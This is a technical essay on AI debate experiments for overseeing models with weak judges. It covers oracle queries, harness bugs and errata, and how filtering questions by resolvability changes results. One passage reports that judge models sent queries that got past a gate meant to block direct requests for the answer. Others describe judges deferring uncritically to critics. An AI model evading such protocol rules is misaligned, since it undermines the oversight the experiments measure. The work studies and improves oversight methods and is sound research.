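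Maiorino's audit of the code found that the harness had turned every "not addressed" into "no" and had garbled nearly all the queries. If an honest debater drew a conclusion that the page didn't state and the oracle replied "not addressed", the judge received a "no", so the harness alone could have caused the larger judge's typical mistake. A "yes" came through unchanged, but because the queries were garbled, it is unclear what the oracle had confirmed. Maiorino and Marcellino retracted the conclusions about mechanism, including both percentages.

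The finding that error rose remained true of the faulty setup. Maiorino estimated the rise at 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.2), which matches the larger judge's average over one and two queries.

### The same transcripts with a working oracle

To find out how much of the rise came from the bugs, Maiorino rebuilt the harness and had judges read the same 318 transcripts again, producing 11,330 verdicts. The six conditions included one with the repaired oracle, one that reproduced the old bugs on purpose, and a placebo in which the judge went through extra turns that gave it no information. He set the rules for interpreting the results before collecting any clean data.

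With the repaired oracle, a few queries still raised judge error by 3.4 points (1.3 to 5.9). Replaying the bugs suggested that they had caused roughly half of the original effect. The extra turns in the placebo raised error by 1.6 points on their own. If the effects are additive, the queries and replies account for the other 1.8 points. This split is rough because Maiorino gives no interval for the placebo.

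In the pilot, judges recovered at larger budgets, which suggested that the trouble was confined to small budgets and that a judge with enough queries would benefit overall. That recovery did not reappear after the repair, so these transcripts no longer supported either conclusion.

Maiorino had set a threshold of four points for going ahead with the full follow-up. The estimate fell below it but the interval extended above it, so he recorded the outcome as indeterminate. The rule for blaming the bugs was met by 0.01 points. He continued with a smaller follow-up under an amendment he had written before collecting the data that would decide it.

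A further test changed how Maiorino interpreted the harm. He gave the queries and replies from these sessions to a judge in a fresh context, laid out as a neutral table. Much of the harm disappeared even though the evidence was the same, so bad information is unlikely to have been the whole problem. He suggests that the conversational form, the division into turns or the judge's commitment to its earlier questions plays a part. On the Keth Blockade question, for instance, a judge that has spent its only query on the lost tin might treat the tin as more important than a judge reading the same fact in a table would, because it chose to ask about it.

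If that is right, an easy remedy would be to have one copy of the judge ask the questions and a second copy read the debate and the replies, then give the verdict.

### New debates, and a control that never ran

Each debater in the original transcripts had known the other's case in advance, and re-judging could not fix that. For Phase 2, Maiorino generated new debates with blind opening statements. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.7-Plus debated, and four models ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-OSS-120B judged. Phase 2 finished on 11 August 2026 with 22,140 verdicts and cost about $173, so other researchers could afford to repeat it.

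Judges with two queries erred 3.9 points more often (2.2 to 5.7) than judges of the same debates without an oracle. The p-value was 0.0006 after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

Ten days later, Maiorino published an erratum. Language models often favour either the first or the second answer regardless of its content. The usual remedy, which the protocol required, is to run each judgement twice with the positions swapped so that the preference cancels out. The code never swapped them, so the correct answer appeared in the same position in both runs. The planned check for position bias used the same runs and so could not have detected the problem. Maiorino withdrew the claims that this was a fully pre-registered mirrored result and that the experiment had passed all its eligibility checks.

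He then reanalysed the data with the two positions weighted equally, again choosing the method before looking at the figures for each position. The estimate rose to 4.56 points (2.89 to 6.25). The interval does not account for uncertainty about what the missing swapped runs would have shown.

A reader who checked the archived script pointed out in a public comment that the two estimates weight the data differently. The original gives equal weight to each of 246 units, each being one debate slot for one question. The reanalysis averages within each question first, then gives the three worlds equal weight. In the reanalysis, queries raised error by 1.44 points when the correct answer was A and by 7.68 points when it was B, and 4.56 is the midpoint. The correct answer was A in 128 units and B in 118. Because this split is nearly even, balancing the positions alone would have moved the original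 3.9 by only about 0.1. Most of the increase to 4.56 comes from the change in weights, so it is not evidence that the effect had looked smaller because of the missing control.

The large gap between 1.44 and 7.68 may have arisen because queries made the judges lean towards answer A, which would raise error when B is correct and lower it when A is correct. This lean can't explain the average rise in error across both positions, but it would mean that part of the harm when B is correct is unrelated to the content of the replies. The two groups also contain different debates, which may explain some of the gap.

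The commenter also calculated how much the swapped runs could have changed the result. If swapping the positions changed the effect of the queries by the same amount in every debate, the balanced estimate would be between 2.1 and 5.9 points, whatever that amount was. If the change could differ between debates, bringing the estimate down to zero would take changes of about 7.9 points, and every debate would have to have run in the position where queries did more harm, which would be an unlikely coincidence. These bounds apply to the estimate for this sample and don't include sampling error.

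Phase 2 gave less support to the idea that the format of the evidence makes judges do worse. Maiorino's "packaging contrast", presumably the same comparison between a conversation and a neutral presentation, is positive when he counts invalid verdicts as mistakes and inconclusive when he leaves them out. Some of the apparent harm from the conversation may therefore come from judges failing to give a usable verdict. The contrast for the content of the evidence held up in the reanalysis.

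### More budgets, two judges

Phase 3 reused the 492 blind transcripts with budgets of zero, one, two, four and eight queries. Screening had reduced seven candidate judges to two, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Each judge gave two verdicts per transcript at each budget, for a total of 9,840. Maiorino was away when the run began, so Claude, Anthropic's AI model, launched it under his written delegation and signed the authorisation with his key. Maiorino disclosed this.

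Giving judges one query raised their error by 3.8 points (1.8 to 5.8). Most of this came from Qwen3.8, whose error rose by 5.3 points (2.5 to 8.2). Llama's error rose by 2.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Maiorino's summary of Phase 3 gives no figures for two, four or eight queries, so it is unclear whether more queries helped.

The harm seems to have been greater for the larger model, which doesn't fit the idea that only weak judges are at risk. But two judges are too few to establish a trend, and before the run Maiorino had ruled out using them to draw conclusions about capability.

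### The final experiment

For the final phase, Maiorino used frontier models and new fictional worlds. He began with a canary, a small trial to catch problems before the expensive run. Judges without queries erred on fewer than 10% of questions, which triggered a stopping rule he had registered in advance, because he considered this too few errors for a rise and fall to show. Two rounds of harder questions failed to raise the error rate, so he and his collaborator changed the debaters, assigning Claude Sonnet 5.5 to argue for the correct answer and Claude Fable 5.1 for the wrong one.

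He discloses that he continued after a stop and does not describe this as a pass. In the main run, judges without queries still erred on only 4.34% of questions, less than half the rate the original rule required. The experiment was workable because of its size. It covered 1,070 questions, each debated once, and seven models judged every debate under each of six conditions. Three of the judges were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), three were Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), and one was Qwen3.8. Each condition therefore had 7,490 verdicts, enough to detect a difference of less than one percentage point.

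| What the judge had | Judge error | Change from no queries |
|---|---|---|
| debate, no queries | 4.34% | |
| debate, 1 query | 5.11% | +0.77 points (0.43 to 1.10) |
| debate, 2 queries | about 4.55% | +0.21 points, not established |
| debate, 6 queries | 4.29% | −0.05 points |
| debate and document | 2.41% | −1.93 points |
| document alone | 0.59% | −3.75 points |

The rise in errors with one query passed the registered test (corrected p = 0.0002), and six of the seven judges erred more often. The rise amounts to about 58 extra mistakes in 7,490 verdicts. Maiorino had decided in advance that a peak of 1.5 points would be large enough to matter, and the interval excludes a peak that large.

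Without queries, the seven judges had an average error rate of 4.34%. About 3 of those percentage points came from Haiku 4.5, which erred 21% of the time. The other six judges averaged about 1.6%.

The estimate fell from about 7 points in the pilot to between 3 and 4 in the next three experiments and to under 1 in the last. The bugs explain much of the first drop. The second is harder to attribute because the worlds, the questions, the debaters and most of the judges had changed. Maiorino concludes that a small query budget can hurt a judge, but that the harm is small for strong judges and appeared mostly in weaker ones.

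Qwen3.8 judged in both of the last two experiments, which allows a comparison. Its error rose by 5.3 points in Phase 3. In the final phase, error rose by an average of 0.77 points across seven judges, or 5.4 points in total. Another 5.3-point rise for Qwen3.8 would have made up nearly all of that total, even though six of the seven judges got worse. Queries therefore almost certainly hurt Qwen3.8 much less in the final phase. Because the judge was the same model, something other than judge strength must have contributed to the smaller effect. The oracle, which was Claude Opus 5.5 in the final phase, is an obvious candidate.

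### The gate against direct-answer queries

Maiorino placed a classifier, which he calls a gate, between the judge and the oracle to stop judges from bypassing the debate by asking the oracle directly for the answer.

The gate failed its agreement check, which tested whether its decisions were reliable enough. Before computing any results, the researchers audited 840 judge sessions and found that about one in ten of the queries the gate had let through broke or possibly broke the rule. Under a worst-case calculation they had fixed in advance, the peak at one query would disappear if rule-breaking queries had flipped the verdict in only about 0.25% of sessions. Maiorino therefore calls the peak "suggestive, not settled".

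He doesn't specify which sessions the 0.25% refers to. If it refers only to the sessions with one query, it would be 19 of 7,490. If it also includes the sessions with two and six queries, it would be 56 of 22,470, almost exactly the number of extra mistakes that make up the peak. If every judge used its one query, around 750 of the one-query sessions contained a query that broke the rule or might have. Between 2.5% and 7.5% of those sessions would have had to end in a wrong verdict because of the query.

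The worst case assumes that the forbidden queries did harm. This would happen on the Blockade question if a judge asked whether the Compact had come out stronger, the oracle found no such statement and replied "not addressed", and the judge took that as a reason to prefer the other side. But with a competent oracle, asking directly for the answer should more often help. If it did help here, the forbidden queries that got past the gate prevented mistakes, and one permitted query does more than 0.77 points of harm. The same uncertainty applies to the claim that a peak of 1.5 points is ruled out, and Maiorino limits that claim to the gate as it ran.

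To resolve this, someone would have to classify every query in the one-query condition, instead of a sample, and recompute the result without the doubtful sessions. Dropping those sessions could bias the result, since judges may break the rule more often on hard questions. When Maiorino posted these results in November 2026, he had not yet published the full report, the code or the data for the final phase, so nobody outside the project could run this analysis.

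### Judges with the whole document

In the last two conditions, judges had the document, so they faced no information gap. They made about 44 mistakes in 7,490 verdicts with the document alone and about 181, four times as many, when they also had the debate. The arguments made them less accurate even though they could look up any claim in the debate. Kenton and colleagues' judges also did best with the article and no debate.

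Having the document lowered the error of judges who read the debate by 1.93 points, while six queries lowered it by 0.05 points, about 3% as much. Marcellino had shown that a large judge made no mistakes with twenty queries, but that test covered only 39 transcripts and used the faulty harness. The later experiments don't establish how many queries it takes to make a worthwhile difference.

None of the six conditions withheld both the debate and the document from the judge, so the results cannot show how much of the judges' success came from the arguments. A language model wrote the wrong answers in the pilot, and if such answers have recognisable faults, such as being vaguer than the correct ones, a judge could often reject them without reading the debate. The human judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues started near 50%, which shows that the questions alone gave little indication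 of the correct answer. A similar check in the pilot would take almost no extra work.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

Extra material can mislead a judge even without an oracle. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results on debates in which the models chose their own positions. The debaters were GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-8B, and the judge was a smaller model from the same family. On programming tasks and visual puzzles, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one.

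The worst case arose when two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a wrong solution to a programming task. The judge, which could reject both, reached the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate and in 62% after hearing from two consultants. Elasky and Nakasako think that when the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. The debate speeches changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the two solutions, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. The consultants' speeches changed 4.6%.

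In the fictional worlds, exactly one of the two answers is correct, so this mistake can't occur. But in both sets of results, some judges would have done better with less to read.

Three months later, Elasky and colleagues found conditions under which debate does help. In their proposer-critic format, the critic ran on the same model as the proposer and was free to agree with it. The weaker judge then decided whether the proposed answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

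They measured success by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it applies the label) and recall (the share of answers deserving the label that receive it). Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

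| Debater and judge | Solves the tasks alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks for itself, consultancy | Judge checks for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
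| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, mainly because their judges approved fewer wrong answers. The gap in task-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairings benefited, since it is almost the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points).

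Elasky and colleagues give two conditions instead. The critic has to recognise wrong answers better than the judge does when it sees the answer alone, and the judge has to treat the criticism as a claim to check. To measure the second, they reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself rather than summarising what the critic had said. For gpt-oss, the share of verdicts with such checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, and to 16% when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement.

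The evidence for the two conditions is weaker than it looks in the table. There are only five pairings, and both conditions failed in each of the two unsuccessful ones. A critic who is no better than the judge can't help, however carefully the judge checks, so these results can't show that checking matters independently. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, so a judge could have checked carefully in those cases but reached its wrong verdicts by trusting the critic without checking. On the programming tasks, the rates come from a sample of about 20 transcripts for each type of outcome.

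The follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, shows signs that judges defer to the critic even when it is wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although this was one of the pairings in which the judge appeared to check nearly everything. The cases in which the critic erred were probably harder, which would lower the second figure anyway. Still, Elasky and his co-authors suspect that the judge often just rubber-stamps the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution independently.

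With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy. One commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges agree more often. The researchers replied with ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an opponent, and the researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial.

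The post also includes mathematics problems, and their results show why the choice of baseline matters. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer, 0.746 with a debate and 0.682 with a consultant. Debate beat consultancy here only because the consultant's one-sided defence lowered the judge's score. The weakest Qwen judge scored 0.625 with the answer alone and 0.575 with the full debate.

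Judges can overrate both a critic's opinion and an oracle's reply. If either is more reliable than the judge, even trusting it blindly improves verdicts on average. Elasky and colleagues found that judges in the successful pairings ended up within three points of the critic's score. In the fictional worlds, an oracle's reply about one detail was usually a weaker guide than the verdict the judges would have reached without it.

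The judges also differ in what they can check. A judge with a program in front of it can work through the critic's counterexample by hand, but a judge without the document has to take the oracle's word on whether the Compact lost its tin. It can still consider, without using a query, whether the tin would have been lost whichever state came out ahead.

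## What filtering by resolvability does to a result

In the three original worlds, one direct query gives the judge the answer on a few questions, but the oracle's replies are tied or misleading on more than half. An average over all 106 questions mixes these classes together, so a researcher might prefer to filter the questions, removing some from the analysis based on their class.

There is a reasonable case for filtering out fully resolvable questions. On these questions, the judge can ask the oracle about one of the answers and ignore the debate. A correct verdict then shows only the oracle's reading comprehension. If queries make judges worse at weighing arguments, including these verdicts will hide part of the harm.

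The class "none" could also distort the average, because when the oracle can't confirm the right answer or reject the wrong one, its replies may add nothing. Suppose queries raise judge error by 8 points on the 47 full and partial questions and have no effect on the other 59. The average over all 106 would be 3.5 points, which a small study could easily miss. Filtering out both the full and "none" questions would leave those on which a judge has to combine the arguments with the oracle's replies, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

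### Whether the two extremes really are useless

A question is classed as "full" based on the oracle's reply to the experimenter. The judge can only get the answer directly if it asks the oracle the same thing, and it might ask about the lost tin instead. Marcellino's judges were supposed to ask about factual assertions made in the debate, and Maiorino's final experiment had a gate to block queries that asked for the answer directly.

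The shortcut also can't hide much harm when judges rarely err, because it can only remove mistakes that the judge would otherwise have made. The larger judge in the pilot erred on 1.9% of debates without queries. If its error rate was the same on the 6 full questions, a perfect shortcut on all of them would lower its overall error by 0.11 percentage points (1.9 × 6/106). For the smaller judge, which erred on 18.6%, the figure would be about 1 point. Anyone deciding whether to give judges an oracle would want to count the correct verdicts reached through the shortcut, since they are one benefit of having an oracle.

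The argument about the class "none" is weaker. That label describes only the replies to direct queries. An oracle that replies "not addressed" to both answers on the Keth Blockade question may still confirm that the Confederacy lost its tolls. The council's question about its eight letters could also fall into this class, yet one query decided that debate. The class also includes the inverted patterns, which mislead the judge. Queries could greatly help or harm the judge on these 59 questions. If they have no effect there, a researcher who keeps those questions will see that in the results.

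### A different set of questions gives a different quantity

Filtering changes the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. If τ_*q* is the change in judge error that queries cause on question *q*, the average effect over a set *Q* of |*Q*| questions is

τ(*Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ τ_*q*, summed over the questions in *Q*.

Removing questions changes *Q*. To see how much this can matter, suppose that queries change judge error by −2 points on "full" questions, +1 on "partial" questions and +6 on "none" questions. These effects are invented, but the class sizes are Maiorino's.

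| Questions kept | Number | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 106 | (−12 + 41 + 354)/106 | +3.6 points |
| partial and none | 100 | (41 + 354)/100 | +3.95 points |
| full and partial | 47 | (−12 + 41)/47 | +0.6 points |
| none | 59 | 354/59 | +6.0 points |

Every figure in the table is correct for its own set of questions. But from the same experiment, a researcher who kept only the "full" and "partial" questions would conclude that queries hardly matter, and one who kept only the "none" questions would conclude that queries do serious harm.

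Removing a class that makes up a share *w* of the questions shifts the average effect by *w*/(1 − *w*) times the difference between the overall average and that class's effect. For the class "full", *w*/(1 − *w*) is only 0.06, so removing that class barely changes the average even though its effect is 5.6 points below average. For the class "none", the factor is 1.26, and removing that class lowers the average by 3 points. Filtering changes the average only when the effect of queries differs between classes, and that difference is then worth reporting.

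Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated open consultancy by keeping only the consultancy sessions where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Judges were less accurate against these self-chosen wrong answers than against assigned ones, although the sessions came from the same data. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions were harder, because a question stays in the "wrong" group only if a strong model gets it wrong, which happened on 12% of questions in the tasks with an article. The filter suited a study of open consultancy, since a model that chooses its own answer would defend exactly those mistakes, but it would have been a poor way to estimate how well judges resist wrong answers in general.

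Filtering is also an extreme form of reweighting, because it gives some questions a weight of zero. The two Phase 2 estimates, 3.9 and 4.56 points, come from different weightings of the data. A commenter on Manifund pointed this out and suggested an appendix to distinguish the two estimands.

### When the labels are wrong

If a researcher filters by class, a labelling mistake changes which questions are included. Suppose the labels had come from the faulty harness, while the debates used the repaired one. The bug would have moved every partial question to "full" or "none". If 20 of the 41 went to "full" and 21 to "none", there would be 26 questions in "full", 0 in "partial" and 80 in "none".

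With the invented effects above, dropping the class "full" would now give (21 + 354)/80, or 4.7 points, instead of 3.95. Nothing in the filtered result would reveal the problem. A researcher who kept all the questions would still get 3.6 points overall. The figures for the separate classes would be wrong, but anyone who found the bug could re-sort the questions and recalculate them. If a researcher had discarded questions before running the debates, someone would have to run the missing debates first.

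### Choosing the filter after seeing the results

A researcher can keep questions from any of seven combinations of the three classes, and under the invented effects the estimates range from −2 to +6 points. The class boundaries add more options, since a lone "yes" could count as full or partial. A researcher who has seen the results can probably find a reasonable argument for whichever version gives the most striking number, even without intending to mislead.

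Even if queries have no effect, a researcher who tests three separate classes at the usual 5% level has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of finding at least one result that looks significant, assuming the tests are independent. Committing to a filter in advance solves this problem, but the filter still changes the estimand and still depends on the labels.

### Classes made from the judges' own queries

Filtering debates by what the judge did, rather than by what the oracle would have replied, can make the treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. For example, a researcher might drop every debate in which the judge asked for the answer directly. Judges ask queries only because the experiment allows them to, so the treatment affects which debates are dropped.

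Suppose judges without queries err on 1% of 80 easy debates and 20% of 20 hard ones, for an overall error of 4.8%. Suppose also that queries don't change any verdict, but that judges with access to the oracle ask it directly for the answer in half of the hard debates and none of the easy ones. If the researcher drops those 10 debates from the query condition, 80 easy and 10 hard ones remain, with an error of 3.1%. Queries then appear to reduce error by 1.7 points, but only because the query condition now has fewer hard debates.

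Dropping the same 10 debates from the condition without queries would fix this example, but it would not be enough if a judge's queries also depended on how a particular reading went. A model can read the same transcript twice and follow the argument only once. If it tends to ask for the answer when it has lost track of the argument, the filter removes its bad readings from the query condition and keeps them in the other. The conclusions would also cover only the debates in which this judge happened not to ask, and a different judge would leave a different set. Removing the sessions that broke the rule in Maiorino's final experiment would carry the same risks.

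Marcellino's account of why judges failed has a related weakness, separate from the bugs. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* classifies only debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them. This can show what went wrong in those debates, but not how often the same thing happened harmlessly. The oracle might have denied a true statement in half of all debates, with judges usually ignoring it, or only rarely, with judges almost always believing it. These would call for different remedies. The larger judge was right in 312 of 318 debates without queries, so queries could improve the verdict in only six. Some verdicts might also have changed on a second reading without queries.

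Filtering by a judge's confidence has the same structure, but someone using debate could apply it in practice, because the judge's confidence is visible even when nobody knows the answer. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues stated how confident they were in each answer. In debates without judge interaction, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from about 88% to 94%, so judges must have been right on only about 77% of the rest. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold, but judges may have been confident about different questions under each method, which makes the filtered accuracies harder to compare.

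Reply patterns avoid this problem if the experimenter collects them before the debates. Each question then has the same label for every judge and query budget, so comparing conditions within a class is fair, even if the label carries little information about the text.

### The project's rule against filtering

Before making any model calls for the Phase 2 plan, Maiorino specified in Amendment A1 that the class annotations "cannot relabel, filter, exclude, or reweight questions". The same amendment waived the human check of the classes.

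The two decisions fit together well. Without the human check, the only evidence that a question in the class "none" was unresolvable was one oracle's reply. These labels are good enough for sorting results, because a reader can discount them and still use the overall figure, but they are a poor basis for deleting more than half of the data.

The timing protects the Phase 2 results better than the earlier ones. When Maiorino adopted the rule, he had already seen how judges did on the same 106 questions in the pilot and in the rerun with the repaired oracle, so he could have had some idea which questions would produce the effect he was looking for. Keeping every question makes this knowledge much less useful.

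However, some of the 63 flags about semantic quality may mark questions that really are ambiguous. A human reviewer might have had good grounds to remove those questions, but the amendment keeps them in.

### When leaving a question out is right

A wrong answer key is the clearest reason to exclude a question. Suppose the key for the Blockade question were wrong and the Compact had really come out weaker. If a query led the judge to the truth, the analysis would count it as harm. Correcting the key and rerunning the debate would be better than excluding the question, since it would keep the question in the data.

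An ambiguous question has no single right answer. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its side. The other twelve were logic problems, and the judge's own faulty reasoning caused eleven of the mistakes. Ambiguity can therefore explain half of the TruthfulQA errors but none of the errors on the logic problems. Kenton and colleagues also used a large collection of exam questions but, as Khan's team had done, left out the business ethics questions, which lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

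Reviewers checking for ambiguity should read every question without knowing which ones the judges got wrong. If they read only the mistakes, they will remove the ambiguous questions that judges guessed wrong and keep those that judges guessed right. This matters a great deal when judges are strong, because their few remaining mistakes may come mostly from ambiguous questions, as Maiorino found in his final phase.

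A leaked answer is another good reason to filter out a question, but it can be hard to tell which answers have leaked. Michael and colleagues point out that the public-domain stories in their experiment were probably in GPT-4's training data. This did no harm when GPT-4 was a debater, since debaters had the story anyway, but a model acting as judge might remember the plot. Khan and colleagues could check for this with their naive model judges, which saw neither the story nor the debate and were right 48% of the time, about chance.

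Radhakrishnan got a less reassuring result with the same dataset in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), which describes an experiment that trained debaters and a judge. A "blind" judge that saw no arguments was right on 67% of the questions. If it could answer some questions and guessed on the rest, it could answer about 34%. Dropping every question it got right would have removed 67% of the questions, about half of them lucky guesses. The rest would have been an odd sample of questions that this judge couldn't answer or was misled by.

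Radhakrishnan instead kept the questions and used the blind judge as a baseline. The judge that read the debates scored 5.9 points higher than the blind judge at the start of training and 10.7 points higher at the end. This approach doesn't require anyone to identify the leaked questions, but leaks still leave less room for debate to improve the judge's accuracy.

Researchers should also exclude trial-run questions from the main analysis. They use a trial to adjust prompts, fix bugs and decide whether to continue, so its results have already influenced the experiment. Maiorino planned to run his Phase 2 trial, or canary, on questions outside the main analysis. Khan and colleagues ranked their debaters on 291 questions and measured judge accuracy on 400 others, so a debater that ranked high only because it suited the first set would have no advantage on the second.

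### How earlier debate experiments chose their questions

The closest precedent for filtering by resolvability is the study by Michael and colleagues. They started with the hard questions in QuALITY, which most of five readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to skim the story, but every reader with unlimited time got right. They then removed the questions that a single quotation might settle.

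Michael and colleagues chose the questions using annotations that existed before the debates, and the choice applied equally to debate and consultancy, so the comparison between the two (84% against 74%) is fair for the questions they kept. It doesn't show how the methods compare when one quotation is enough to settle the question. Consultancy might do much worse on those questions, because a dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive passage, or it might not, because the judge could get the passage by asking. Michael and colleagues also warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with those of earlier QuALITY experiments, in which debate had failed to help. They credit the different result mainly to a larger gap in knowledge between judge and debaters, but differences in how they sampled the questions also contributed.

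Requiring every careful reader to agree did not remove all the doubtful questions. Most questions had three such readers and the rest had five. A question that each reader independently has a 90% chance of getting right passes 73% of the time with three readers and 59% of the time with five. After the debates, the debaters rated the official answer as fully arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%, though they think the true ceiling could be higher. So up to 7.5 percentage points of the 16% error rate in debates might come from the questions.

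Khan and colleagues also selected hard QuALITY questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and judged to have an unambiguous answer. This filter suits an experiment that needs a reliable answer key, but it also removes the disputed questions for which people might most want a debate.

A question can be hard for someone skimming a story but easy to settle with evidence. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were much more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they saw both the quotations and the arguments. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that verified quotations account for most of the judges' accuracy on this dataset, and that the opening statements may already be enough to answer the questions. Selecting questions that are hard for skimmers can therefore still leave many for which the judge hardly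 needs the debate.

Kenton and colleagues reused the same 400 questions as one of nine tasks, so their results show what testing on QuALITY alone would have missed. Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone mostly disappeared on tasks without a hidden article. Khan's team had found that more persuasive debaters made judges considerably more accurate, but this effect was smaller and less consistent across the nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the original finding may not extend reliably beyond QuALITY. The earlier study measured the effects of debate on one carefully selected kind of question, so neither result shows that it was mistaken.

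The way researchers build the answers can also introduce selection. Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem, then used one right and one wrong solution as the competing answers. A problem that the model solved all 32 times would have had no wrong solution to use, so the easiest problems presumably dropped out, even though nobody set out to remove them.

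Radhakrishnan chose 500 test questions at random from 2,086 and used the rest for training. Because the choice was random, accuracy on those 500 estimates accuracy on the whole pool. But the pool contained only questions that fewer than half of the skimming readers had answered correctly, so the result applies only to questions that are hard to answer by skimming.

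## How to report results by resolvability class

A researcher can stratify the results to show how the effect of queries varies between classes. The analysis keeps every question, and the write-up gives the overall effect first, then the effect in each class. A reader who distrusts the classes can use the overall effect alone.

Before any judge reads a debate, the researcher classifies every question by the oracle's replies to the two direct queries, using the same model, wording and harness as the experiment. This takes 212 queries for 106 questions. Because the classes are set first, the judges' performance can't influence them.

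After the debates, the researcher averages the change in judge error over the *n_c* questions in each class *c*, which gives the class effect τ_*c*. The overall effect is the sum of each class's share times its effect,

τ = Σ *w_c* τ_*c*, where *w_c* = *n_c*/*n*.

With Maiorino's counts, this is 0.057 τ_full + 0.387 τ_partial + 0.557 τ_none. Readers can use the formula to check that the class figures agree with the overall one. A 10-point change in τ_full would move the overall effect by only 0.6 points. The formula gives every question equal weight. A researcher who weights them differently should say so, since different weights explain most of the gap between the two Phase 2 estimates.

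Each class gets a line with its number of questions, the error rates with and without queries, the difference between them, and a 95% interval. The error rates belong there because queries can't help much in a class where judges rarely err.

The last step is to test directly whether the effects differ between classes. A significant effect in "none" but not in "full" doesn't show that queries do harm only in "none". With six questions, the interval for "full" would include zero under almost any plausible effect. A permutation test shuffles the class labels among the questions many times and recalculates the spread of the class effects, Σ *n_c*(τ_*c* − τ)², each time. If 2% of the shuffles produce a spread at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. Shuffling only within each fictional world prevents differences between worlds from looking like differences between classes.

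Neither *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* nor Maiorino's updates up to November 2026 report an effect for any class. The updates break results down by judge and query budget. Since labels for the original questions already exist, the Phase 2 results could be broken down by class without new debates. Labeling the 1,070 questions in the final experiment would take 2,140 direct queries, far fewer than the 44,940 verdicts in the main run. A program could assign the classes without access to those verdicts, so labels made now would be nearly as trustworthy as labels made before the experiment.

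### Why intervals must resample questions

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports 318 verdicts per condition, but these come from three debates on each of 106 questions. An unusually persuasive wrong answer may mislead the judge in all three debates on a question. If the three verdicts on each question always agreed, the 318 verdicts would carry no more information than 106.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for this loss, the design effect: DEFF = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of verdicts per question and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect for three debates per question would be 2, and the 318 verdicts would count as only 159 independent ones. With one query, the larger judge's error rate is 8.8%, and the standard error of that rate would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 percentage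 points.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises averaging the answers to each question, then computing the standard error from those averages. The standard error also needs correcting when several questions share a passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. The correction was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models on their research proposals. Resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened its intervals by 11% to 27%.

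A bootstrap within classes suits the experiments here. From each class, the program draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the class contains. It keeps all the debates and verdicts for each drawn question, under every query budget, and then recalculates the effects from the whole sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses 4,000 such samples to compare methods of scoring language-model reasoning, with questions grouped by subject and difficulty.

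Keeping both conditions of a question together matters because judges tend to fail on the same questions with and without queries. The variance of a difference is Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*), so this overlap makes the difference more precise than it would be if the two error rates were independent. In the final experiment, treating the one-query and no-query verdicts as unrelated sets would give the 0.77-point rise an interval of ±0.68 points. Maiorino's interval is half as wide, even though seven judges read each debate. Pairing presumably increased precision there by more than the repeated verdicts reduced it.

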